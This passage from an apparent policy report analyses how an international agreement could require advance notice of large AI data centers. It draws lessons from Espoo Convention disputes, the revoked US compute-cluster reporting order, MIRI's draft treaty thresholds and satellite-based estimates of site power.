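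A data center on the list must also meet the second condition, likely harm across a border, and most won't. At Forssa, the Finnish agency expected significant effects on the climate, mainly from manufacturing the computing equipment, and on protected species such as the flying squirrel unless the builder took precautions. During a long power cut, the generators could push nitrogen dioxide above the legal limit several kilometres away, but not as far away as Sweden or Estonia. Climate effects cross borders, but the convention excludes impacts of an exclusively global nature. The agency notified the city of Forssa and the neighbouring municipality of Tammela of the environmental report, and its conclusion does not mention any foreign state.

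No cross-border notice for a data center is known from 2025 or 2026, but one may exist, since notices are scattered across national registers. *Transboundary environmental impact assessment*, from Finland's environmental administration (Ymparisto.fi), reports a sharp rise in cross-border assessments, but its examples are wind farms, nuclear plants and pipelines.

If Forssa had posed a risk to other states, they would have been warned in good time, at least seven months before any permit, plus the construction time of the first building. The developer filed its assessment plan on October 14, 2025, and the authority published it eight days later, which would have been the last day for notifying neighbours. The agency finished its conclusion on May 28, 2026, and no authority may permit the project without it.

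### Ostrovets

Belarus has built a nuclear power station at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. It chose the site before informing Lithuania. After almost two years of work, the convention's compliance body, the Implementation Committee, found in a report of April 15, 2013 that this was a breach, according to *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*, by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In 15min's *Espoo Committee* (2013), Lithuania's environment minister listed further breaches, including failures to inform the Lithuanian public properly and to examine alternatives.

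In June 2013 Belarus sent Lithuania a 1,000-page environmental report, with a Lithuanian translation that confused power plants with vegetation. Builders poured the first reactor's foundation that November. The parties to the convention next met in June 2014 and decided that Belarus had been in breach when it began construction. They also asked it to seek an independent assessment of the site from the IAEA, according to NucNet's *Belarus nuclear plant in non-compliance with Espoo Convention*.

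At a 2017 meeting in Minsk, the parties postponed their next decision, according to the Lithuanian delegation's *Non-compliance case concerning the Ostrovets nuclear power plant*. On February 7, 2019, the parties ruled that Belarus had violated the convention in choosing the site, according to *Belarus chose NPP construction site in violation of Espoo Convention*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The finding, quoted in Charter 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*, was that the environmental documents mentioned other locations and the criteria for choosing among them, but did not contain enough information to justify the choice of Ostrovets.

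Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied that the convention contains no test of "sufficient" information, and that the committee had never explained what was missing. Belarus had a point about the test, because the convention asks for a description of reasonable alternatives "where appropriate" without specifying how much detail is enough. A notice for an AI data center would be easier to enforce if it were a form with fixed fields, such as megawatts, number of chips and start date, because anyone could see which were empty.

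The plant first supplied electricity in November 2020. On December 11, the parties reaffirmed the breach at a meeting organised by Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply*. The Lithuanian Environment Ministry's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* reports that the parties have also noted that Belarus made too little progress on the recommendations of the Espoo Convention Implementation Committee. The committee was still following up in 2023. None of these decisions moved the plant or stopped its construction.

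Lithuania had plenty of warning, since it complained in 2011, nine years before the plant produced electricity. It objected that Belarus had chosen the location before consulting it. If an AI agreement aims only to let other states prepare for a new site, notice given after the location is chosen but years before start-up would be early enough.

### Hinkley Point C

In March 2013 Britain gave planning consent for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station on the Bristol Channel, without notifying other states under the convention. It had concluded that significant harm abroad was unlikely. Energy Voice reports that the site is 150 miles from the Irish coast and that the convention's Implementation Committee wrote to Britain expressing a "profound suspicion of non-compliance".

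The committee found against Britain in 2016. Construction was close by then, so the committee recommended that Britain ask the states that could not rule out significant harm whether notification would still be useful (An Phoblacht, 2016). Ireland had shown little interest in pressing the matter. The campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment complained that the Irish government's 2013 reply to the committee omitted the effects that the government's own radiation institute predicted for Ireland after a major radioactive release.

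At the 2017 meeting in Minsk, the parties did not endorse the committee's recommendations. In a letter to Germany on July 28, the UK government (2017) denied any breach but offered Germany a chance to comment on the environmental information, more than four years after planning consent. Construction went ahead, and in June 2026 the British nuclear regulator was inspecting how the builder managed design changes during installation and commissioning, according to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026).

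The dispute was about the meaning of "likely". A serious reactor accident is very unlikely, so on an ordinary reading Britain didn't have to notify anyone. The committee thought that Britain should have notified the states an accident could affect, however small the chance. Britain also lost a case over Hinkley under the Aarhus Convention, a separate treaty on public access to environmental information. The Aarhus committee held that authorities must consider how bad an accident would be even if the risk is very small, according to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*.

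Britain's reading fits the text better, but it defeats the purpose of notice for rare disasters, which are what a reactor's neighbours worry about. An AI agreement would have the same problem, since a government that approves a data center is unlikely to describe it as a probable cause of catastrophe. The agreement should not let the host state decide whether its own project is dangerous enough to report.

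Some states now notify widely. On April 10, 2026, Finland notified nine countries of a small reactor planned at Kuopio, according to the Finnish Environment Institute's *Notification in accordance with Article 3 of the Convention* (2026). The nine included Austria, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. Lithuania's policy is that states should in some cases receive information even about projects that are very unlikely to affect them, according to its Ministry of Environment's *Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*.

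### What would work for AI data centers

An AI agreement could use a list, as the Convention does, but drop the harm test. Whether a site exceeds 100 megawatts of IT power is a factual question that meter readings and equipment records can settle. This would mean more notices about harmless sites, but the Finnish and Lithuanian examples suggest that governments can tolerate the extra notices.

Espoo's deadline for notice, which is when the state informs its own public, would also be useful for data centers. But a company's announcement should count as well as the government's, because a company may issue a press release long before any authority informs the public. Sites that nobody announces would still need a fallback deadline, such as the start of construction.

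The right to ask about an unreported project would help most with projects that stay just below a threshold. If satellite images show enough cooling equipment for 150 megawatts and the host has reported nothing, another state could demand the figures and, if necessary, an inquiry. The inquiry's experts would have to measure the site's capacity, which is easier than predicting how a canal will affect a river delta. They might finish in weeks with access to the site, but the agreement would have to guarantee it.

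Other parts of the convention fit AI badly. Smoke and fallout usually do most damage close to their source, so it makes sense to notify neighbouring states. An AI system trained in one country can be used on the other side of the world the same day, so notice of an AI data center should go to every party to the agreement.

The Espoo procedure is also public, although Article 2(8) lets states protect commercial secrets and national security. Technology companies have resisted disclosing even environmental data. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, secured a clause in EU law that keeps environmental figures for individual data centers from the public. The European Commission still collects these figures. Companies may therefore accept a confidential notice between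 governments more readily than a public one.

Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States and China, and neither is a party to the convention. The United States and Russia signed it but never ratified it, and China never signed. States sometimes notify non-parties voluntarily, according to UNECE's guide, but they don't have to. Finland addressed its reactor notice to nine countries but not to Russia, which is closer to Kuopio than any of them.

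## The United States rule on reporting large computing clusters

The United States never ratified the Espoo Convention, but from October 2023 to January 2025 it had a domestic order on reporting large AI computing clusters. A *cluster* is a group of computers joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. President Joe Biden issued the order, and his successor, Donald Trump, revoked it before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules. It required companies to report to the US government but did not require the government to notify other states. Treaty drafters can still learn from the order because it made reporting depend on computing capacity, which officials had to work out how to measure.

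### The order and the proposed rule

Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its location and total computing power. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^20 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) per second, which the Commerce Department could later replace.

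A separate threshold for AI models was set at 10^26 operations over a whole training run. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach that total in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real clusters achieve much less than their theoretical maximum. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for the main stage of training, which would lengthen the run to between 33 and 77 days. A cluster at the reporting threshold could therefore train a reportable model in roughly one to three months.

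In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), with several changes to the definition of a cluster.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 10^20 operations per second "for training AI" | More than 10^20, "for AI training, without sparsity" |
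| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location | A single data center | No such condition |
| A multiplication plus an addition | Not specified | Counts as two operations |
| Number format | Not specified | Not specified |
| Timing | On acquisition, development or possession | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

The proposed rule dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data center, so it would also have covered clusters spread over several sites if the links between them were fast enough. It would have applied to anyone located in the United States and to US companies' foreign branches.

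The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is a light burden for companies that spend billions on chips. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) nevertheless objected to the use of computing thresholds.

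The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and the proposal lost its basis. A state that had promised other states advance notice would have lost its main source of information. A treaty duty to give notice should therefore rest on a statute, which a new president can't cancel alone.

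The reports would also have been hard to share. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry. That law bars the government from disclosing what it collects unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Builders could have notified the government, but the government would have needed a presidential decision to pass the information on.

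### How much warning the proposed rule would have given

Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering the following six months. A company that expected to acquire a cluster on October 14 would have had to report it on April 15, six months ahead. If it expected the cluster on October 16, it would not have had to report it until July 15, three months ahead.

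Under the proposed rule, a company's first notice would be only an email. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The rule listed topics that the questions had to cover, such as safety tests and the protection of models against theft. The list left out the cluster's location and capacity, although the order had required companies to report both.

If the government then took 60 days to inform other states, they might hear about a cluster as it was starting up. If the company built quickly, the cluster could already be running by then. Suppose xAI had decided on April 16 to build a cluster and finished it in 122 days, the time it reportedly took to build its first Colossus. Its notice would have been due on July 15, a month before the cluster opened on August 16. With 30 days for the company's answers and 60 for the government to pass them on,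 other states might not have learned of the cluster until mid-October.

The proposed rule could also have given much more warning, depending on what "developing" a cluster means. If development starts when the builder breaks ground, a notice would have been due three to six months before that, perhaps two years before the first chips ran. If it starts when the chips arrive, the lead time would have been a few months at most. The department defined neither "developing" nor "planned". Tying the start of development to a dated event, such as a signed construction contract, would settle the question, as with the decision to build in the nuclear rule.

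A site's capacity in operations per second is also hard to know early, because builders often choose their chips after construction has begun. The site in the first chapter, with 127.5 megawatts of IT power, would have a capacity of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second if filled with 100,000 H100s, 1% below the threshold. NVIDIA's newer GB200 racks use about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, so the same building could hold about 75,000 of those chips. Each performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would put the site at 1.9 times the threshold. The builder could truthfully say at ground-breaking that it planned to stay below the threshold, then exceed it a year later by changing its chip order. Under a rule based on computing capacity, a site's capacity should therefore be calculated using the most powerful chips on the market until the builder has committed to a chip model.

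### From operations per second to chips

To convert the threshold into chips, divide it by what one chip can do:

number of chips = 10^20 ÷ operations per second per chip

The number of H100 chips needed to reach the threshold depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so reaching the threshold takes about 101,000 chips. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which reduces the count to about 50,500.

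Two other choices about how to count operations matter as much. The first is whether to use the doubled speed that chipmakers often advertise. Chips reach that speed by skipping zeros in models that contain many of them in a regular pattern, which engineers call *sparsity*. The second is whether to count one operation or two when a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which AI chips usually do in one step.

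| How to count | Trillion operations per second per H100 | H100s at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, multiplication and addition as one operation | 495 | 202,000 |
| 16-bit | 990 | 101,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,980 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit | 1,980 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,960 | 25,300 |

The highest count is eight times the lowest. The proposed rule excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication plus an addition as two operations, which leaves the two rows for ordinary 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* had already pointed out that the order didn't make clear which precision to use, and the department didn't settle the question. A company with 60,000 H100s would have been well below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and 19% above it in 8-bit. Its lawyers would have chosen 16-bit,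 which nothing in the text prohibited.

The gap is wider for newer chips, which can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. The threshold equals about 40,000 of the chips in a GB200 rack at 16 bits but only 10,000 at 4 bits. A rule that fixes the number format must also specify the version of the chip. Denain and Wu use an 8-bit speed of 1,513 trillion operations per second for this generation of chips, which matches a slower plug-in card and would put the threshold at 66,000 chips.

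The simplest solution is to write "16-bit, without sparsity" into the rule, but a company could get around it by buying chips that are mediocre at 16 bits and excellent at 4. US export controls already use a more robust method, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits and takes the highest result across formats. An H100 scores the same at 8 bits as at 16, because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. A threshold of 1.6 × 10^21 on this scale would equal about 101,000 H100s in either format.

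The order sensibly used a cluster's theoretical maximum speed instead of the speed it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume that clusters reach 15 to 35% of the maximum, so a rule with the same threshold based on actual speed would let a builder have three to seven times as many chips before reporting. Officials can also calculate the maximum from an equipment list before the site opens.

Data centers have since outgrown the threshold. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), or about five times the threshold when measured in 16-bit operations. xAI is aiming for 1.4 million at Colossus 2, about 14 times the threshold. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speeds, so using another number format would change these multiples somewhat.

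Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that the amount of hardware needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that rate held for three years, a model that needed 101,000 H100s when Biden signed the order would need fewer than 4,000 by October 2026. Scher and Thiergart recommend a lower threshold than the order's, and the threshold in a later draft treaty starts at 16 chips. An agreement meant to cover the most powerful sites can raise its threshold as data centers grow, but one meant to cover every site able to produce a dangerous model has to lower it as training methods improve.

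### Whether to exempt inference

The order measured a cluster's capacity "for training AI". *Training* creates or improves a model, while *inference* runs a finished one, for example to answer a customer's question. "For training AI" most naturally describes what the chips could do, so a cluster used only for inference would still count if its chips could train models. But a company could have argued that the phrase covered only clusters built for training, and that its own site was exempt.

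An explicit exemption for inference has some appeal because training is the step that creates new abilities, and a government may not want to report the sites that run its hospitals' or its army's software. It would also mean fewer notices, but the reduction would be small at a threshold this high. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, enough for at most 200 clusters of 100,000. Many chips are in smaller sites, so the real number is lower. Even if the stock triples every year, officials could handle the notices for some time.

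An exemption for inference-only sites would also make the system more intrusive. An ordinary notice needs only a place, a size and a date. To show that a site only runs inference, the builder would have to reveal its network design and its customers, and later let someone check what the chips were doing, so companies that want privacy are better off reporting the site.

The laboratories' spending shows how hard it would be to draw the line. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, the last spread over several years. Inference was a little under a third of the total. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that also went on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute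 goes to R&D*.

Most of the rest doesn't go on training finished models either. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The remainder paid for experiments, models that the companies never released, and *synthetic data*, which is training material written by other models. (These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.)

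Producing synthetic data is technically inference, although its purpose is to train a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts is also inference, and Denain and Wu describe the whole method as inference-heavy. An exemption for inference could therefore cover a site used full-time to help build the next model. The proposed rule defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, but did not specify whether producing the data counts.

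This kind of work may grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2027 the leading company will use 20% of its computing on synthetic data, 35% on experiments and 5 to 10% on running AI systems that do research, with about 20% each for training runs and outside customers. If the forecast is even roughly right, the exemption would cover much of the work that matters most to an AI agreement.

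An operator can also switch an H100 from serving customers to training by loading different software. The user of a whole site can change too. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent the entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A foreign government that had classified either site by its first user would have been wrong within a few years.

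Finally, inference itself can be dangerous. The more chips a company or an army has, the more copies of a finished model it can run, and those copies could search for weaknesses in computer networks or carry out AI research. Scher and Thiergart expect that inference on existing models will sometimes pose substantial risks, and that monitoring may then have to cover it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats large-scale development and deployment together, and sets the lower limit for both at thousands of AI chips in use for several months.

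US law already has a definition that doesn't separate AI training from inference. A July 2025 White House order meant to speed up permits covers data centers with more than 100 megawatts of new load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". If builders can claim faster permits under this definition, they can hardly object that a duty to report the same four uses is unworkable.

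### Signs of purpose before a site opens

An exemption would be easier to defend if outsiders could recognise an inference site from its equipment. Network speed is the best available sign. During training, groups of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), a full set of corrections in 16-bit format is 200 gigabytes. Sending that every ten seconds requires a link of 160 gigabits per second. When the same group only answers questions, it sends out text. A group of 128 chips, each producing 1,000 words or word fragments per second, would need about 4 megabits per second, some 40,000 times less.

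Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to restrict what a site can do. The operator would connect a group of, say, 128 chips with fast links but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could then serve a large model but could hardly take part in a big training run. Inspectors could check the cables before the site opened.

Reinforcement learning weakens the restriction, because the group could generate attempts and send them out as text. But the group would also need regular copies of the updated model, and a one-trillion-parameter model in 8-bit format would take 22 hours to arrive over a link of 100 megabits per second. The slow link would hinder this kind of training but not prevent it, and the owner could install faster switches later.

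Network speed is easier to game as a test for who must report. Large AI clusters commonly give each H100 a 400-gigabit link. A builder willing to accept slower training could have stayed below the proposed rule's 300-gigabit threshold by installing 200-gigabit links. The order's 100-gigabit threshold would have covered that builder, but it also covers more of the ordinary data centers, where links of this speed are common. Network speed is therefore more useful as a detail to include in the notice than as a test for who must give one.

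Memory is less informative. Running a one-trillion-parameter model in 8-bit format takes about one terabyte for the model itself, plus space for users' conversations. Training it with standard methods takes around 16 terabytes. But 100,000 H100s have 8,000 terabytes of memory, far more than either job requires. A builder might choose chips with extra memory to serve long conversations, but those chips are also useful for training.

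Chip type helps distinguish training from inference only when the chips are highly specialised. Some companies make chips so specialised in inference that training on them is impractical. Most AI chips can do both, whatever their name. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's Trainium chips to serve customers as well as to train models. Scher and Thiergart think it may be extremely difficult or impossible to make a chip that a determined state could not use for training, and that designing and testing one would take at least two years. Chips may also be ordered late, as little as three months before delivery.

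An agreement could therefore require notice of every site above the threshold, including its intended use. Other states could give less attention to a site with slow outside links and inference chips, and more to one with a fast network throughout. The host state would have to update the notice if the use or the main tenant changed, as the tenant did at Colossus 1. The order left unclear whether a company that rents a whole cluster "possesses" it, so an agreement should also specify whether the owner or the tenant has to report the change.

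## A draft treaty that counts chips

The requirements in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, start at 16 H100s, whereas the US order required a report at roughly 100,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full draft. The treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

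The draft treaty describes an agreement that the United States and China would run together, each with a veto. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep records of chips and coordinate inspections. No government has adopted the draft, and its authors concede that the political will for it doesn't exist.

The purpose explains the low threshold. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Some models from 2025 already exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. Someone could break a ban that strict with fairly modest hardware, so the draft has to cover it.

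### What counts as a cluster

The draft regulates the *covered chip cluster*, a set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. H100s usually come eight to a server, so a cluster of two servers is just small enough not to be covered, but a cluster of three is covered. A single GB200 rack, with 72 newer chips, has about 11 times the threshold capacity.

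The draft avoids the US rule's confusion over number formats by scoring chips with the method from US export controls. It also has no exemption for inference.

The authors chose 16 chips partly by working out how long a cluster would take to reach the two training limits:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second per H100, and half of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, reaching the monitoring limit of 10^22 operations in about 7.3 days and the ban's limit of 10^24 in two years. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the monitoring limit in about a week, but a banned run would take so long that other states might well discover it.

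### When other states would learn of a new site

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and send the Technical Body a register. The register lists the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The state must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, at home or abroad. The Technical Body must approve each transfer.

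All these deadlines, which are in Article V, depend on chips. No article contains a separate duty to announce planned construction. Article IV requires a report before a large training run. Article VI tracks new chips from the factory until their installation in a declared facility, and makes sales subject to authorisation. An appendix on how the United States and China might work up to the full agreement comes closest, suggesting that they confidentially exchange data center locations and capacities once a year, but it doesn't mention planned sites.

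The omission is odd because the authors cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for declaring assets. That treaty required governments to tell each other when they authorised a replacement battleship and when the shipyard laid its keel, long before the ship was ready for service.

Suppose a builder breaks ground on January 1, 2028, and wants the first chips delivered on July 1, 2029. Under the 14-day rule, the first notice is due on June 17, 2029, more than 17 months after construction begins. If installation takes four weeks, the chips start running on July 29, six weeks after the notice. Approval of the sale might reveal the project earlier, since buyers often order chips 3 to 12 months before delivery. But the draft doesn't specify whether the seller needs approval before signing the contract or only before shipping. It also doesn't specify whether the application must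 name the site.

Notice could also come after the cluster is running. If a company has 12 H100s in each of two buildings and connects them with a fast cable, it has created a covered cluster of 24 without moving any chips. The 14-day rule doesn't apply. The company's government must ensure that the chips are in a declared facility, but the only deadline for reporting them is the next update of the register, up to 90 days later.

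Late notice does limited harm under the draft, because the Technical Body can refuse to approve a transfer until inspectors have installed their cameras and meters. An agreement that required only notice would lack that power, so it would need a longer lead time. Even under the draft, late notice would make the building itself harder to check. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the design of data centers, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Inspectors can do this far more easily during construction than two weeks before the chips arrive.

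The draft treaty follows chips instead of buildings for reasons that Scher and Thiergart gave before it was written. They argued that inspectors can't count on recognising every worrying data center. About 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and a state could spread a secret cluster across several of them. Chips are easier to follow from the start because nearly all the advanced ones come from a few factories.

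The register would also revive Iran's fear that declared sites become targets. Article XII allows states, as a last resort, to destroy AI hardware by force if they have credible evidence that someone is using it to pursue superintelligence. The authors see an advantage in having chips in a few declared places, where they are easier to disable. India and Pakistan exchange the coordinates of their nuclear sites under a promise not to attack them, but this draft would require states to declare locations under an agreement that permits attacks. A government might accept that for sites already visible to satellites, but it would have little reason to volunteer the location of a site it had only just planned.

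### Which clusters outsiders can find

A register is useful only to the extent that other states can notice what is missing from it. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes, and they suggest in an appendix that registration be phased in, starting with the largest clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | How hard to find | Phased deadline |
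|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

Cooling equipment supports these estimates, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few ordinary buildings of that size have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with common air-conditioning units.

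The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin and comes from a single project, a program that classifies satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The threshold also reflects how much heat a data center produces rather than how much computing it can do. By the power figures used earlier, 10 megawatts of IT power can run about 7,800 H100s, or enough GB200 chips to equal nearly 15,000 H100s.

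Deliberate hiding makes detection even harder. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, mention building data centers underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have no traceable owner.

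Phasing in registration would give inspectors time to deal with the largest clusters, which hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues admit that it would also give states more time to hide the rest. The timetable also conflicts with Article V of the draft's main text, which allows 120 days. A state that followed the timetable could leave a cluster of 50 H100s unregistered for almost two years.

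An advance notice rule could use the same idea by requiring longer notice for larger sites. A year's notice is reasonable for a campus that takes two years to build but far too long for a few servers that a technician can install in a week.

### Whether 16 chips is too low

Sixteen H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Such a cluster could not produce anything like a leading model, since a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the largest by late 2025, would take it a thousand years. Even models trained at that scale had not caused a catastrophe, so a critic can reasonably ask why anyone should monitor a cluster this small.

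Other proposals set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would start licensing at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The draft's limits on training are also low compared with existing law. A reader of MIRI's online explanation pointed out that the EU's AI Act presumes serious risk from 10^25 operations and that a California law starts at 10^26. Those thresholds are 10 and 100 times the level at which the draft bans training.

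The same reader suggested that political feasibility, rather than safety analysis, had determined the limits in existing law. MIRI agreed and replied that its own explanation had concentrated on safety. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to create superintelligence, and MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff, when the sensible thing is to brake. Training methods also keep improving. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years, and 16 H100s could train it in 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

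The authors add that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed the threshold by accident. They chose 16 rather than a lower number partly because smaller clusters are so hard to find, but they may lower it to 8 later. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably even now.

That concession is a serious problem for the draft, because a laboratory that obeys would have to move its chips into a monitored facility, while one that cheats would probably get away with it. But a higher limit would let more people train banned models without breaking the hardware rules. If the authors are right about the danger, a low limit that is hard to enforce is still better than a high one.

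A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is clearly too low for advance notice. A laboratory can buy three servers and have them running within days, which leaves no construction period in which to give notice, and other states would receive a notice for every sizeable university purchase. A threshold of around 10,000 would work much better, because sites of that size take months to build and other states would have a fair chance of noticing an unreported one.

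### Expected chip count as an early trigger

An agreement could keep the draft's unit but require notice earlier, when a builder expects to install more than a certain number of H100-equivalents. The weakness, as with the US threshold, is that the builder may change its chip order after construction begins. A hall with 12 megawatts of IT power can hold about 9,400 H100s, so with a threshold of 10,000, a builder planning to use those chips would not have to give notice. If the builder later switched to GB200 chips, the hall could hold the equivalent of about 17,800 H100s.

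A builder may not control which chips it gets. According to the think tank IFP, NVIDIA reportedly moved production capacity from its older H200 chips to its new Vera Rubin series to meet American demand, and backlogs of orders for the newest chips are growing. A builder who planned around one model may have to wait or take another, so even an honest forecast could be wrong by a factor of two.

Governments can base rules on the number of chips a buyer expects to order if the buyer is about to order them, because by then it knows roughly what it wants. According to a press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki, a draft US export rule would have given a fairly simple review to shipments of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, and required companies building bigger clusters to get clearance before they applied for a licence. For a data center, though, the buyer may reach this stage only a few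 months before the chips arrive.

Sales records can't fully replace the builder's forecast, because they identify the buyer but not necessarily the site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but a company with ten campuses can order 200,000 chips and decide later where to put them.

Expected chip count could still work as a trigger if the agreement also limited how many chips the builder could install. The first notice, at ground-breaking, would give the planned number and the maximum the building could hold. The builder could install no more than the planned number until, say, 180 days after filing an amended notice. For a builder who had given no notice, the limit would be the notice threshold. In the example, the switch to GB200s would leave almost half of the hall's capacity idle for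 six months. Idle capacity is expensive, so a builder who thought a switch was at all likely would report the higher number at the start. Some builders would exaggerate the number, but that would only produce more false alarms.

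## Huawei's Horinger campus and thresholds set in megawatts

Cooling equipment is usually visible from above and indicates how much power a site can use, so other states can check a threshold in megawatts more easily than one in chips. The Horinger campus of Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, is a good test of such a threshold. The campus, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has opened one building at a time, and foreign researchers have worked out its size largely from satellite images.

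In November 2026 the campus had about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which projects 141,000 on 351 megawatts in early 2028. (Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity.) Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. It still has only about 3% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that China can use, counting chips rented abroad, by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

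### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from a satellite image to megawatts. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The last step is:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

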